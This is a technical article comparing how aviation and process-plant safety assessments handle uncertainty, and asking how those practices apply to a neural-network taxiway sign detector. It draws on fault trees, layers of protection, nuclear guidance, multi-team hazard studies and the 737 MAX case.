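# Uncertainty management in safety assessment: aircraft and process plants compared with AI-enabled systems

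## Safety assessment, uncertainty and learned components

Safety assessment is the branch of engineering concerned with what in a system could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and how sure assessors can be of their answers. Aircraft makers and the operators of chemical works, refineries and nuclear power stations have practised it for decades, as their regulators require. Some of the systems they assess now include parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it as a set of rules. Such a part, together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, is a learned component.

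### Hazards, causes and safety objectives

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a tank filled past its safe level or an aircraft rolling towards a closed taxiway while its crew has no warning. Civil aviation uses the near-equivalent term "failure condition". A hazard cause is a fault, condition, action or interaction that can bring about the hazard. Examples include a valve that sticks open, a wrong figure in a specification, and a technician leaving a switch in the wrong position.

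Assessors grade each hazard by severity, the worst harm it could credibly cause. Severity determines the safety objective, which is the highest probability of the hazard that they will accept. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the grades for large passenger aircraft. It describes one acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that an aircraft's systems are safe.

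| Severity | Typical effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million |
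| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The figures are averages over the life of all aircraft of a type, and they supplement engineering judgement. For instance, no single failure is allowed to lead to a catastrophe, even if its calculated probability is very low. The FAA does not require manufacturers to calculate the probability of minor failure conditions, because it regards ordinary good industry practice as enough.

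### An aircraft assessment

The safety assessment of an aircraft starts with its functions and considers the equipment later. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, identify what would happen if each function were lost or malfunctioned, and grade the severity of the result. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a small example at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which the function is to warn the crew of a taxiing aircraft that they are nearing an area marked by a No Entry sign. Without the warning, a distracted crew might enter a taxiway in the wrong direction or roll onto a road that crosses it. The two failure conditions, loss of the alert and malfunction of the alert, are both graded minor because pilots look out for the signs themselves and the alert is an extra layer of protection.

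The grade at this stage depends on what happens when the function fails, not on how the aircraft will detect the sign, so a neural network and a radio beacon would get the same grade.

In the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers work out how failures of a proposed design's parts could combine to produce each failure condition, and they divide the safety objective among the parts. Their usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram that works down from the hazard, through "and" and "or" gates, to the basic events that could cause it. The probabilities of two rare events roughly add if either event is enough, and multiply if both must happen, provided the events are independent. Engineers therefore check separately for shared causes, such as a fire or a common design mistake. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they instead start from each part, list the ways it can fail and trace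 the effects upwards. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they model the system as control loops and work out when giving, withholding or mistiming a command would lead to a hazard.

The system safety assessment comes last. Once the design exists, engineers check it against every objective using test results, component failure data and the completed analyses. A further assessment covers all the aircraft's systems together.

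Numerical budgets have so far applied only to hardware. Relays wear out, and records of many relays give a failure rate. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code rather than wear, and the aviation guidelines for software deliberately assign no probability to such mistakes. A program instead receives a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be specified, built and checked. The level rises with how severe the program's failure would be. The FAA's practical reason for relying on rigour is that nobody can test every state of a complex, integrated system.

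### A plant assessment

Process plants use a different sequence of steps for much the same purpose. It usually starts with a hazard and operability study. A team of designers, operators and maintenance staff goes through the plant drawings section by section and combines guide words with physical quantities to describe deviations, such as "no flow", "reverse flow", "more pressure" and "less temperature". For each deviation that could occur, the team records the causes, the consequences and the safeguards already in place. For a storage tank that fills from a pipeline, the team might list a level sensor that reads low and an inlet valve that sticks open as causes of "more level", and a spill of flammable liquid as the consequence.

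A layer of protection analysis then gives a rough estimate of the scenario's frequency. Suppose the tank's level control fails about once in ten years, and an independent alarm and the operator who responds to it fail to prevent the spill one time in ten. The spill would then occur about once in a hundred years. If the company tolerates it no more than once in 50,000 years, another layer must reduce the frequency 500-fold. An automatic shut-off of the inlet could do that, and the required reduction determines its safety integrity level, the industry's grade for such functions. Level 1 covers reductions of 10 to 100 times, and each higher level, up to 4, covers the next factor of ten, so this shut-off needs level 2.

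A safety integrity level sets both the maximum probability that a function fails when needed and the rigour with which engineers must develop that function, including any software in it. Aviation keeps these two requirements separate.

### Kinds of uncertainty

The numbers in both sequences depend on things the assessors do not fully know. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in its guidance on risk assessment: aleatory uncertainty, which comes from the random nature of events, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge. For example, uncertainty about which day a standby pump will fail to start is aleatory, while uncertainty about how often pumps of that type fail to start is epistemic, and better records would narrow it.

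Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty often occur together. Engineers treat the wind on a building as random, but as Li points out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, they estimate its statistics from limited historical data, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain. The classification also depends on the modeller. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. An analyst who has only fleet statistics will treat the sticking of a valve as chance, while one who can inspect that valve for corrosion will treat much of the same uncertainty as epistemic, because an inspection could remove it. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) note that this ambiguity is familiar in conventional risk assessment, and that some people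 consider it unimportant as long as it doesn't change the decision.

Epistemic uncertainty itself comes in three forms, which the NRC calls parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. A cooling system with two standby pumps shows the difference. (The probabilities that follow are invented for the purpose.)

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values in an agreed model. The analysts assume that each pump has a fixed probability of failing to start, and they estimate it from past failures. Failures are rare, so they have little data, and maintenance records do not always show whether a recorded fault would have stopped the pump from working. Assume that either of two pumps can cool the vessel alone and that they fail independently. If the analysts estimate each pump's failure probability as 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 50, they will calculate a 1 in 10,000 probability of losing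 cooling, when the real probability is 1 in 2,500, four times as high.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the structure of the calculation. The analysts may be unsure whether one pump is really enough under accident conditions. If the vessel needs both, the failure of either defeats the system, and the probability of losing cooling rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50, even though the pumps are just as reliable as before. More pump failure data would not settle which figure is right, despite the 200-fold difference, because the answer depends on heat and flow.

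Incompleteness, the more usual word for completeness uncertainty, concerns what is missing from the model altogether. The analysts may have left out earthquakes on purpose and written that down. They may also have failed to think of debris that blocks the intake the two pumps share. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that the error here has a direction. A risk model adds up only the accident causes that its makers know of, so it underestimates the risk, and for a new system the known causes may be a small fraction of the total. Nor does the calculation give any warning of this. As Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, observes, a factor outside the model does not widen the error bars on the result; it has no effect on them. (Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the prose of his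 review. The point about error bars holds regardless, since an interval calculated from a model can reflect only what went into the model.)

Each of these three can also be known or unknown, depending on whether the assessors are aware of the gap. The omitted earthquakes are a known uncertainty, and the debris is an unknown one. Assessors normally know when a pump's failure rate is uncertain, but they may make an assumption about the number of pumps so habitually that nobody notices it.

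In practice, the boundary between known and unknown uncertainties depends as much on who speaks up as on what people know. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes an imagined safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment can work in a certain flight profile. The project managers have known since the design phase that the operating specification is missing, but have not followed it up. A junior engineer wonders whether the pilot will have too many tasks, but doubts that the point matters and keeps quiet. The missing specification is a known uncertainty that the project has neglected. The question about the pilot's workload remains unknown to everyone else, so the assessment omits it.

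### How a learned component comes about

At the centre of a learned component is a model, a mathematical rule that turns an input into an output. For a model that recognises signs, the input is the array of numbers that makes up a digital image and the output is "sign" or "no sign". The developers choose only the general form of the rule, nowadays usually a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with a great many adjustable numbers. They then collect images and label each with the right answer. A training program repeatedly runs the images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Finally, the developers test the model on new images to check that it generalises, meaning that it gives right answers for inputs that were not in its training data.

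Those inputs should come from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a sign detector, these conditions might include the airports, weather, light and range of distances.

Some models continue to learn in use. Others are frozen, which means that the developers fix the adjustable numbers when training ends. Pai points out that frozen models are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. The answer for a particular image will therefore be right every time or wrong every time. The standby pump, by contrast, can start on Monday and fail to start on Tuesday under what look like the same conditions. Ordinary software is also deterministic, but when it gives a wrong answer, an engineer can usually find the line of code or the requirement at fault, whereas a trained network has no such line to find.

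A frozen model may still look erratic to the crew. Two pictures of the same sign taken a tenth of a second apart are different inputs, because their pixels differ, and the model may recognise the sign in one and miss it in the other. Its answer to each possible scene was fixed when training ended, and chance enters through the scenes that the aircraft happens to meet. The movable line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is therefore important here. Assessors can reasonably treat the images the camera will deliver on a given day as random, which makes that uncertainty aleatory. Their uncertainty about which images the model gets wrong is epistemic, because those errors are fixed but unknown to them.

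Both of these differ from predictive uncertainty, which is a model's estimate of the uncertainty in one of its outputs. That estimate can be low even when the assessors have good reason for doubt.

### The No Entry sign detector

The system that Pai assesses, adapted from an earlier case study of an aircraft emergency braking system, uses a frozen model of this sort. Software converts video from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft into a series of images in the format used to train the network. The network, a type commonly used for images, classifies each one according to whether it contains a No Entry sign. Further software checks the results for 12 images together and confirms a sign if enough of them are positive, in any order. A calculation of failure probabilities determines how many positives are required and how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. Once a sign is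 confirmed, the braking controller triggers a crew alert through the flight warning system. The original design can also apply the brakes automatically, but Pai does not consider that function.

The window is limited to 12 images because there is little time for detection. Pai assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (about 15 metres a second), a detection distance of at most 85 metres, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and braking of up to six metres per second squared. The aircraft would then travel some 46 metres before the pilot brakes and another 20 before it stops. By this rough arithmetic, about 19 metres remain for the detector, a little over one second of travel.

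The alert can malfunction by sounding when there is no sign or by staying silent when there is one. Pai concentrates on missing alerts. The earlier case study had counted a missing alert as a loss of the function, as though the equipment had stopped working. Pai corrects this by pointing out that an alert can be missing because the network did not recognise the sign, even when the camera, the computer and the warning system are all working.

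Malfunction of the alert is a minor failure condition, so its safety objective is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The fault tree in the case study gives missed signs a share of that objective, 4 in 10,000 per flight. It then halves this share, on the assumptions that an average flight lasts four hours and that the aircraft meets two No Entry signs. The learned component must therefore miss a sign in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

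### Three senses of "the same"

Whether such a detector needs the same uncertainty management as conventional avionics or a process plant may depend on whether the comparison concerns the assessors' duties, their methods, or the numerical standard the system has to meet.

The duties of uncertainty management are its most general part because they don't depend on the technology. *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment* (Leong, 2018) reduces them to three: identifying uncertainties, documenting them, and tracking them through the life of the system so that somebody can act on them. An engineer who suspects that a detector performs badly on faded paint must do the same three things as one who suspects that a pump will fail in a hot room.

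Methods are less certain to carry over. A fault tree for the alert can go down through the warning system and the braking controller to the event "detector misses the sign", but it stops there because the network can miss the sign without any smaller part inside it breaking. Pai keeps the fault tree and enters the network's insufficient performance as a basic event, alongside the random hardware failures. He acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice, in which a basic event with a probability is a hardware failure.

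It is unclear what the detector's numerical standard should match. The accepted probability of a failure condition depends on its severity, so it is the same for the alert as a whole whether or not the design includes a neural network. For individual components, conventional practice sets a probability for hardware and a grade of development rigour for software. Pai expects regulators to demand both of a learned component. For the sign detector, that would exceed what conventional equipment in its place has to show, since the FAA does not ask for a probability calculation for minor failure conditions on large aircraft.

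## How aviation and process plants handle uncertainty, and how well

Process plants handle doubtful failure data more formally than aviation does. Nuclear regulators have written the fullest guidance on how analysts should treat each kind of uncertainty. Researchers have tested how well some of these assessments work, mostly outside aviation.

### Failure rates for aircraft hardware

An engineer who needs a failure rate for a relay takes it from service records of similar relays, the supplier's tests or a published handbook. None of these sources matches the new installation exactly. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers, in its circular on system design, to identify and justify the assumptions, data and analytical techniques behind each result, including the failure rates, how long a fault may stay hidden and the independence of failures. Engineers can use experience with similar equipment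 as justification if they allow for differences in design, duty and environment. If the acceptability of a failure condition depends on something they cannot fully justify, they should make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty.

ARP4761A, from the standards body SAE International, is the industry's guide to aircraft safety assessment methods. It is used alongside ARP4754B, a guide to aircraft development under which developers state their assumptions, pass them on to the people who rely on them, and support them with data.

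None of this requires engineers to calculate an error bar. They compare an average probability with the safety objective and explain their doubts about that average in the text that justifies their assumptions. The sign detector's target of 2 misses in 10,000 is based on an average of two No Entry signs per flight. If the aircraft met six signs per flight, the same share of the objective would allow only about 0.7 misses in 10,000. The assessors would have to defend the figure of two with airport data or design for more signs, whether or not the detector contained a neural network.

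The objective for catastrophic failures depends partly on a guess. According to the FAA, serious accidents historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million flight hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number the FAA itself describes as arbitrary, and divided the total equally among them, which allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the objective for each one and still have three times the total accident rate that regulators intended to allow.

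### Rigour for aircraft software

Aviation software follows DO-178C, a guideline from the US body RTCA. Developers assign the software a level from A, for programs whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for programs with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the author of the work must check many of them. The objectives include tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and testing each logical decision to show that every condition in it affects the outcome. Level D, for minor failure conditions, has 26 objectives and would apply to conventional software for the No Entry alert.

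The aim, as Pai notes, is to find and correct development errors. RTCA left out failure probabilities because the available methods for estimating the errors left after verification did not give reliable enough results. Meeting level A does not justify entering "one in a billion" as a program's failure probability in a fault tree, because the level includes no estimate of how many errors remain. A companion guideline, DO-254, applies the same approach to programmable chips and other complex electronics, whose designs can also contain errors.

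### Layers of protection and confidence bounds in process plants

Layer of protection analysis of the tank that fills from a pipeline called for an automatic shut-off that makes spills 500 times rarer. The method multiplies round figures. Analysts allow for uncertainty by choosing cautious values and by counting a layer only if it works independently of the other layers and of the event that starts the scenario. If the tank's alarm uses the same gauge that gave the level control a false reading, the alarm does not count as a layer. The estimated spill frequency without the shut-off then rises from once in 100 years to once in ten, and the required reduction rises from a factor of 500 to 5,000, which moves the shut-off from safety integrity level 2 to level 3. If the analysts were wrong about whether the alarm shares that gauge, the required reduction would be wrong by a factor of ten, and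 the calculation would not show the error.

The probability that the shut-off fails when needed must then be no more than 1 in 500. Its parts sit idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If a part fails at a constant rate and technicians test it once a year, a fault will have lasted half a year on average when they find it. The probability that the part is not working at a random moment is therefore about half its failure rate multiplied by the test interval.

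In this invented example, the sensor and its controller together contribute 0.0006 to the shut-off's probability of failure. Users of similar valves have recorded one dangerous failure in 500 valve-years, so the best estimate of the valve's failure rate is 0.002 a year, which gives a failure probability of 0.001. Adding the two gives the shut-off a failure probability of 0.0016, or 1 in 625, and it passes.

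A single failure is weak evidence of a failure rate, so two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, use confidence bounds. Under IEC 61511, engineers must use an upper confidence limit of at least 70%, meaning a rate calculated by a method that would understate the true rate in no more than 30% of cases. For *n* failures in a total operating time *T*, the 70% limit is χ²/(2*T*), where χ² is the 70% point of the chi-squared distribution with 2*n* + 2 degrees of freedom.

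| Valve record | Best estimate per year | 70% upper limit per year | Failure probability of the shut-off at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 500 valve-years | 0.0020 | 0.0049 | 0.0030, or 1 in 330: fails |
| 10 failures in 5,000 valve-years | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0018, or 1 in 540: passes |

Both records give the same best estimate, but only the longer one supports the design. With the shorter record, the owner could still pass by testing the shut-off every six months, which would roughly halve its failure probability. IEC 61508 also has a stricter route, in which engineers improve the system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets its target.

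A confidence limit of this kind accounts for little besides the small number of observations. It stays the same even if the recorded valves handled clean water and the new one will handle a sticky liquid. To address such differences, IEC 61511 relies on evidence of "prior use". The plant owner documents how the device has performed in similar operating conditions, how much experience there is, which specific version it covers, and how the manufacturer controls quality and changes. Software mistakes are not assigned a failure rate here either. Instead, developers follow the techniques that IEC 61508 sets out for the safety integrity level.

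### The nuclear scheme

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out what the NRC expects of a reactor operator who uses a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to support a request such as a change to the plant. It treats parameter, model and completeness uncertainty separately.

Analysts handle uncertain parameters by replacing single values with probability distributions. They run these through the model and usually compare the mean of the result with the regulator's guideline. They must take care when several parts share the same data, because multiplying the parts' mean failure probabilities then understates the chance of losing them all. For example, two standby pumps might each be able to cool a vessel alone and have the same failure probability, which analysts think is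 equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 19 in 1,000. The mean is 1 in 100, and multiplying the two means puts the probability of losing both pumps at 1 in 10,000. But whichever value is right applies to both pumps, so analysts should average the two possible products instead. This gives 1.8 in 10,000, nearly twice as much.

Analysts treat model uncertainty differently because they seldom have grounds for assigning probabilities to rival models. They list the places where no agreed model exists, work out which of these could affect the decision, and repeat the calculation with credible alternatives. They can skip this where there is a "consensus model", meaning one that experts have published, reviewed and widely adopted, and that the NRC has accepted for the same kind of application. Drouin and colleagues warn that such models are often somewhat conservative, which can hide other contributors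 to the risk.

When analysts know that a model omits something, they can add it or use a deliberately pessimistic estimate to show that it would not matter. Drouin and colleagues concede that no analysis, probabilistic or not, can help with gaps that nobody knows about. For these they rely on defence in depth (successive barriers that do not all depend on one another), safety margins, and monitoring of the plant after the decision.

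### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

One way to test a risk calculation is to have several teams analyse the same plant independently. The European Union funded such an exercise, the ASSURANCE project, from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries assessed a store that supplied ammonia to a fertiliser works. The teams included a regulator, a consultancy and several research institutes. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and asked its staff questions.

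Each team first identified hazards in its own way, then analysed the same eleven accident scenarios. Six teams calculated frequencies, while the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require. The table gives the highest frequency divided by the lowest for some of the scenarios, first with each team's own assumptions and then after the organisers fixed inputs such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries.

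| Scenario | Own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the spread in the estimates for pipes arose because the teams interpreted the plant differently. One team counted 10 metres of the main feed pipe and another 1,000, and one assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute some of this to the exercise itself, because the scenarios were ambiguous and the teams had little contact with the plant's staff. Other differences could arise in any assessment. The teams used different collections of failure data, or took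 different numbers from the same collection, and they considered different causes of failure.

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the spread that remained under common assumptions as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm. But their tables show that estimates for the ship unloading arm also still differed by a factor of about 600. Disagreement about the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold between the rounds. The project's report gives no reason for that change.

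The estimates for the truck unloading arm show how heavily a result can depend on which causes a team includes. One team divided the event into mechanical rupture, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It found general failure data only for mechanical rupture and had to estimate the others by judgement. Those estimates made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest frequency would have been 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's result exceptionally pessimistic, and it may have been. But a truck driving off while still connected is a credible accident, and a team that uses only the data for mechanical rupture will get a lower number whether or not the other causes matter.

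Estimates of the consequences varied too. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the distance at which the gas would kill about 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently, a disagreement that more failure data would not have reduced. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one considered a break in 40% of the roof.

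The teams agreed better on which accidents were more likely. All six that calculated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last in the first round, and four of them ranked the ship unloading arm first. When a plant must decide where to spend money on safety, the order may matter more than the absolute values. But a numerical safety objective depends on the absolute value, and a factor of 600 spans more than two safety integrity levels.

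Giving an error range does not necessarily capture the full uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team gave an error range with its result. The ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams' central estimates. Each range could reflect the doubts a team had about its result, but not the choices it had made without noticing the alternatives.

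### How much a hazard study finds

All seven teams in the ammonia exercise identified the most important hazardous events, although the scenarios they chose differed substantially in detail. This agreement is encouraging, but comparing teams cannot reveal a hazard that all of them missed.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried to estimate how many hazards two teams had missed. The teams belonged to two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same number of hours on the early safety work. Independent safety auditors compared the two hazard logs, the records each team kept of hazards, causes and countermeasures. The estimate used a method that biologists apply to animal populations. If one team finds *N*₁ hazards,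 the other finds *N*₂, and *N*₁₂ appear in both lists, the estimated total is *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

Halfway through the assessment phase, the contractors had identified 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 67.5, so the first contractor had found about two-thirds of the hazards and the second about half. By the end of the phase they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. The estimated total was then just under 47, of which they had found about 85% and 87.5%. Some of the omissions were simple. For example, one contractor listed exposure to excessive vibration and the other did not.

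These percentages are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams tend to find the obvious hazards, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total. A hazard that is hard for everyone to see may add nothing to the estimate.

Caseley and colleagues also compared how the contractors had graded the 35 shared hazards. The contractors agreed on the severity of 23. Their grades differed by one level for seven hazards, by two levels for three, and by three levels, the difference between negligible and catastrophic, for two. Most of the discrepancies came from differences in design, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials. Still, in any industry that derives its safety targets from severity, an error in severity can lead to the wrong target. On the FAA's scale, one grade changes the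 accepted probability by a factor of 100.

The best-known measurements for process plants come from Suokas's dissertation in Finland, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. Suokas had separate analysts carry out hazard and operability studies of the same plant, and used other methods to find what the studies had missed. Caseley and colleagues report his figures. The studies found 89% of the hazards they are meant to find when compared with everything identified in the experiment, and 71% when compared with accident reports. Agreement between analysts on hazards reached 100% in one of three experiments, but agreement fell as low as 50% when the comparison also included the events that lead to an accident and standing weaknesses in the plant. Analysts thus agreed more on what could go wrong than on how it would happen, which fits the disagreement over the truck unloading arm.

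These are small studies, and the Finnish one dates from the 1980s, but later authors are no more optimistic. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and note that neither hazard and operability studies nor failure modes and effects analyses guarantee completeness. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a conference paper on process hazard analysis (PHA), makes the same complaint about review meetings, drawing on investigations of industrial accidents. None of this evidence concerns aircraft directly, but it is relevant because aviation also depends on groups of experts imagining what could fail.

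### Margins, redundancy and service experience

Defenders of conventional practice can accept all of these findings. They reply that nobody relies on the calculated number alone. Designers add margins and redundant equipment because they expect the analysis to be incomplete, and operators correct what the designers missed. Commercial jets now have well under one fatal accident per million flights, which would be hard to explain if mistakes in safety assessment regularly went unchecked.

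Repeated study may also help. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), which concerns Indonesian oil and gas facilities, found that teams became better at identifying safeguards when they revisited their earlier studies.

Margins protect against unforeseen causes, but only those that affect the quantity the designer added the margin to. For example, a thicker tank wall resists an unexpected rise in pressure whatever causes it, but doesn't protect against a truck driving off with the unloading arm attached.

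The benefit of redundancy depends on failures being independent, which is itself an assumption in the model. Two sensors that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a technician's calibration error, the probability of losing both is about 6 in 10,000. Most of that risk comes from the shared cause, so a third sensor exposed to it would hardly help. For this reason, aviation engineers look for shared causes separately, but the search has the same weakness as any other hazard study.

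The ammonia exercise also shows that counting protections without considering how good they are can mislead assessors. The team that counted independent failures ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents and accidents involving the ship unloading arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the order the other teams had calculated. One barrier that almost never fails can protect better than three poor ones. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also relies on counting, but aviation uses it in addition to a probability calculation.

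Service experience is the strongest part of the reply, especially for mature equipment. Flying for 20 million hours exposes a design to many combinations of weather, wear and human error that no hazard review meeting would have listed. This experience is less useful when the equipment or its use changes, and the first operators of a new design fly without it. Testing before certification is too short to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The good accident record also reflects the whole system, including trained pilots, maintenance and accident investigation, so it cannot show that a particular safety assessment was complete or would be good enough without those other protections.

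### Where the two sectors differ

| Source of uncertainty | Aircraft | Process plants |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | Probability per flight hour | Frequency per year, and probability of failure when needed |
| Too little failure data | A justified estimate, made more conservative where the result depends on it | An upper confidence limit for automatic safety functions, cautious round figures for other layers |
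| Mistakes in software | Development assurance level | Development techniques set by the safety integrity level |
| Doubtful assumptions | Justification, or a demonstration that the conclusion does not depend on them | Rules on independence and cautious values |
| Causes nobody has thought of | No number; the single-failure rule, margins and reports from the fleet | No number; extra layers and repeated hazard studies |

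Aviation and process plants differ most in how they deal with scarce data, partly because they gain experience differently. Hundreds of nearly identical aircraft of each type are in service, and their operators report faults to one manufacturer. A chemical plant is often the only one of its design, so its owner uses failure rates from other sites and has more reason to ask how large the sample was.

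For the No Entry alert, engineers following aviation practice would assign failure rates to the camera, computer and warning system, and level D to the conventional software. Neither sector would quantify the chance that the list of causes was incomplete, although Caseley and colleagues found that comparing two hazard logs was neither difficult nor expensive once a second team had done the work. In Leong's view, existing assessments tend to ignore unknown uncertainties, and the people responsible rarely keep good track even of the known ones.

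## Recording and tracking suspected hazard causes

Doubts get lost mainly because of how projects run. Leong and colleagues point out that a team with limited time analyses the causes it already understands, and that the facts that would settle a doubt often arrive late. During design, a specification may still be a draft, a subcontractor may not have built its part, and nobody may have decided exactly how crews will use the system. By the time the answers arrive, the project may be run by different people who do not know that anyone was waiting for them. Doubts can also grow after design, for example when operators connect a system that was simple on its own to several others.

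This account is based on experience and reasoning, not on a count of how often assessors lost track of doubts in past assessments. Official reports on the Boeing 737 MAX describe one such case in detail.

### An assumption about pilots

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had a new flight control function, MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In both accidents, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

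Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the company graded this failure condition as major in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it promptly. Boeing checked the grade in simulator tests that reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as airspeed and altitude warnings and a shaking control column. The Board found that the crews in the accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

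The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its 2020 final report that Boeing employees had seen reasons for doubt. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic, whereas federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The aircraft still entered service with the four-second assumption and the reliance on a single sensor unchanged.

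On the FAA's scale, a catastrophic failure condition must be 10,000 times less probable than a major one, and no single failure may cause it. If Boeing had accepted that some pilots would need ten seconds to respond, it would have struggled to justify a design in which one bad sensor could trigger MCAS.

Boeing had the ten-second result in writing, so documentation alone was not enough. Somebody also needed the duty and the authority to refute the result or change the grade. Even that might have failed. The committee also describes strong cost and schedule pressure, and a company under such pressure can ignore a formal record as easily as a test result.

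### A checklist of causes

An uncertainty record lists a suspected hazard cause, an owner, and the evidence that would confirm the cause or rule it out. In the method Leong proposes for producing and using these records, engineers identify doubts, decide which to pursue first, and track each one until somebody can resolve it. They add these steps to whatever analysis they already use, such as a fault tree.

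The first step uses a checklist with six headings. The right-hand column contains invented questions about the storage tank that fills from a pipeline.

| Heading | Examples from the checklist | A question it might prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Expertise, fatigue, distraction, complacency | Would a tired operator on the night shift respond to the high-level alarm? |
| Organisation | Supervision, conflicting goals, supplier management | Does anyone check the work of the contractor who calibrates the gauges? |
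| Technology | Interfaces, corrosion, leaks, software | Could the inlet valve corrode and stick open? |
| Process | Procedures, maintenance, task overload | Do technicians bypass the automatic shut-off during repairs? |
| Information | Assumptions, missing data, incomplete specifications | Was the valve chosen from a draft specification? |
| Environment | Weather, lighting, regulation, economic pressure | Could ice block the tank's vent? |

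Leong divides the six headings into 15 groups containing more than 300 possible causes, taken from publications on safety, human error and project management. He combined these sources because specialised lists cover only their own field. For example, one well-known list of human errors includes complacency and confusion but no technical faults such as cracking.

The diagrams that engineers analyse have similar gaps. Leong and colleagues compared the six headings with ten types of diagram that the UK Ministry of Defence uses to describe military systems. They judged that no type covered all six. None fully represented human causes, and eight left out the environment. A team that looks for hazards only in a diagram of the system's functions is therefore likely to find technical causes and overlook, say, a shortage of trained staff.

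A checklist can only prompt people to consider causes that its compilers thought of. When the team has missed one of these causes, the checklist turns an unknown uncertainty into a known one. A cause that neither the team nor the compilers thought of stays unknown. In the accepted version of their paper, Leong and colleagues ask that users always be reminded that the list does not contain every way safety can suffer.

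### Writing the doubt as a causal link

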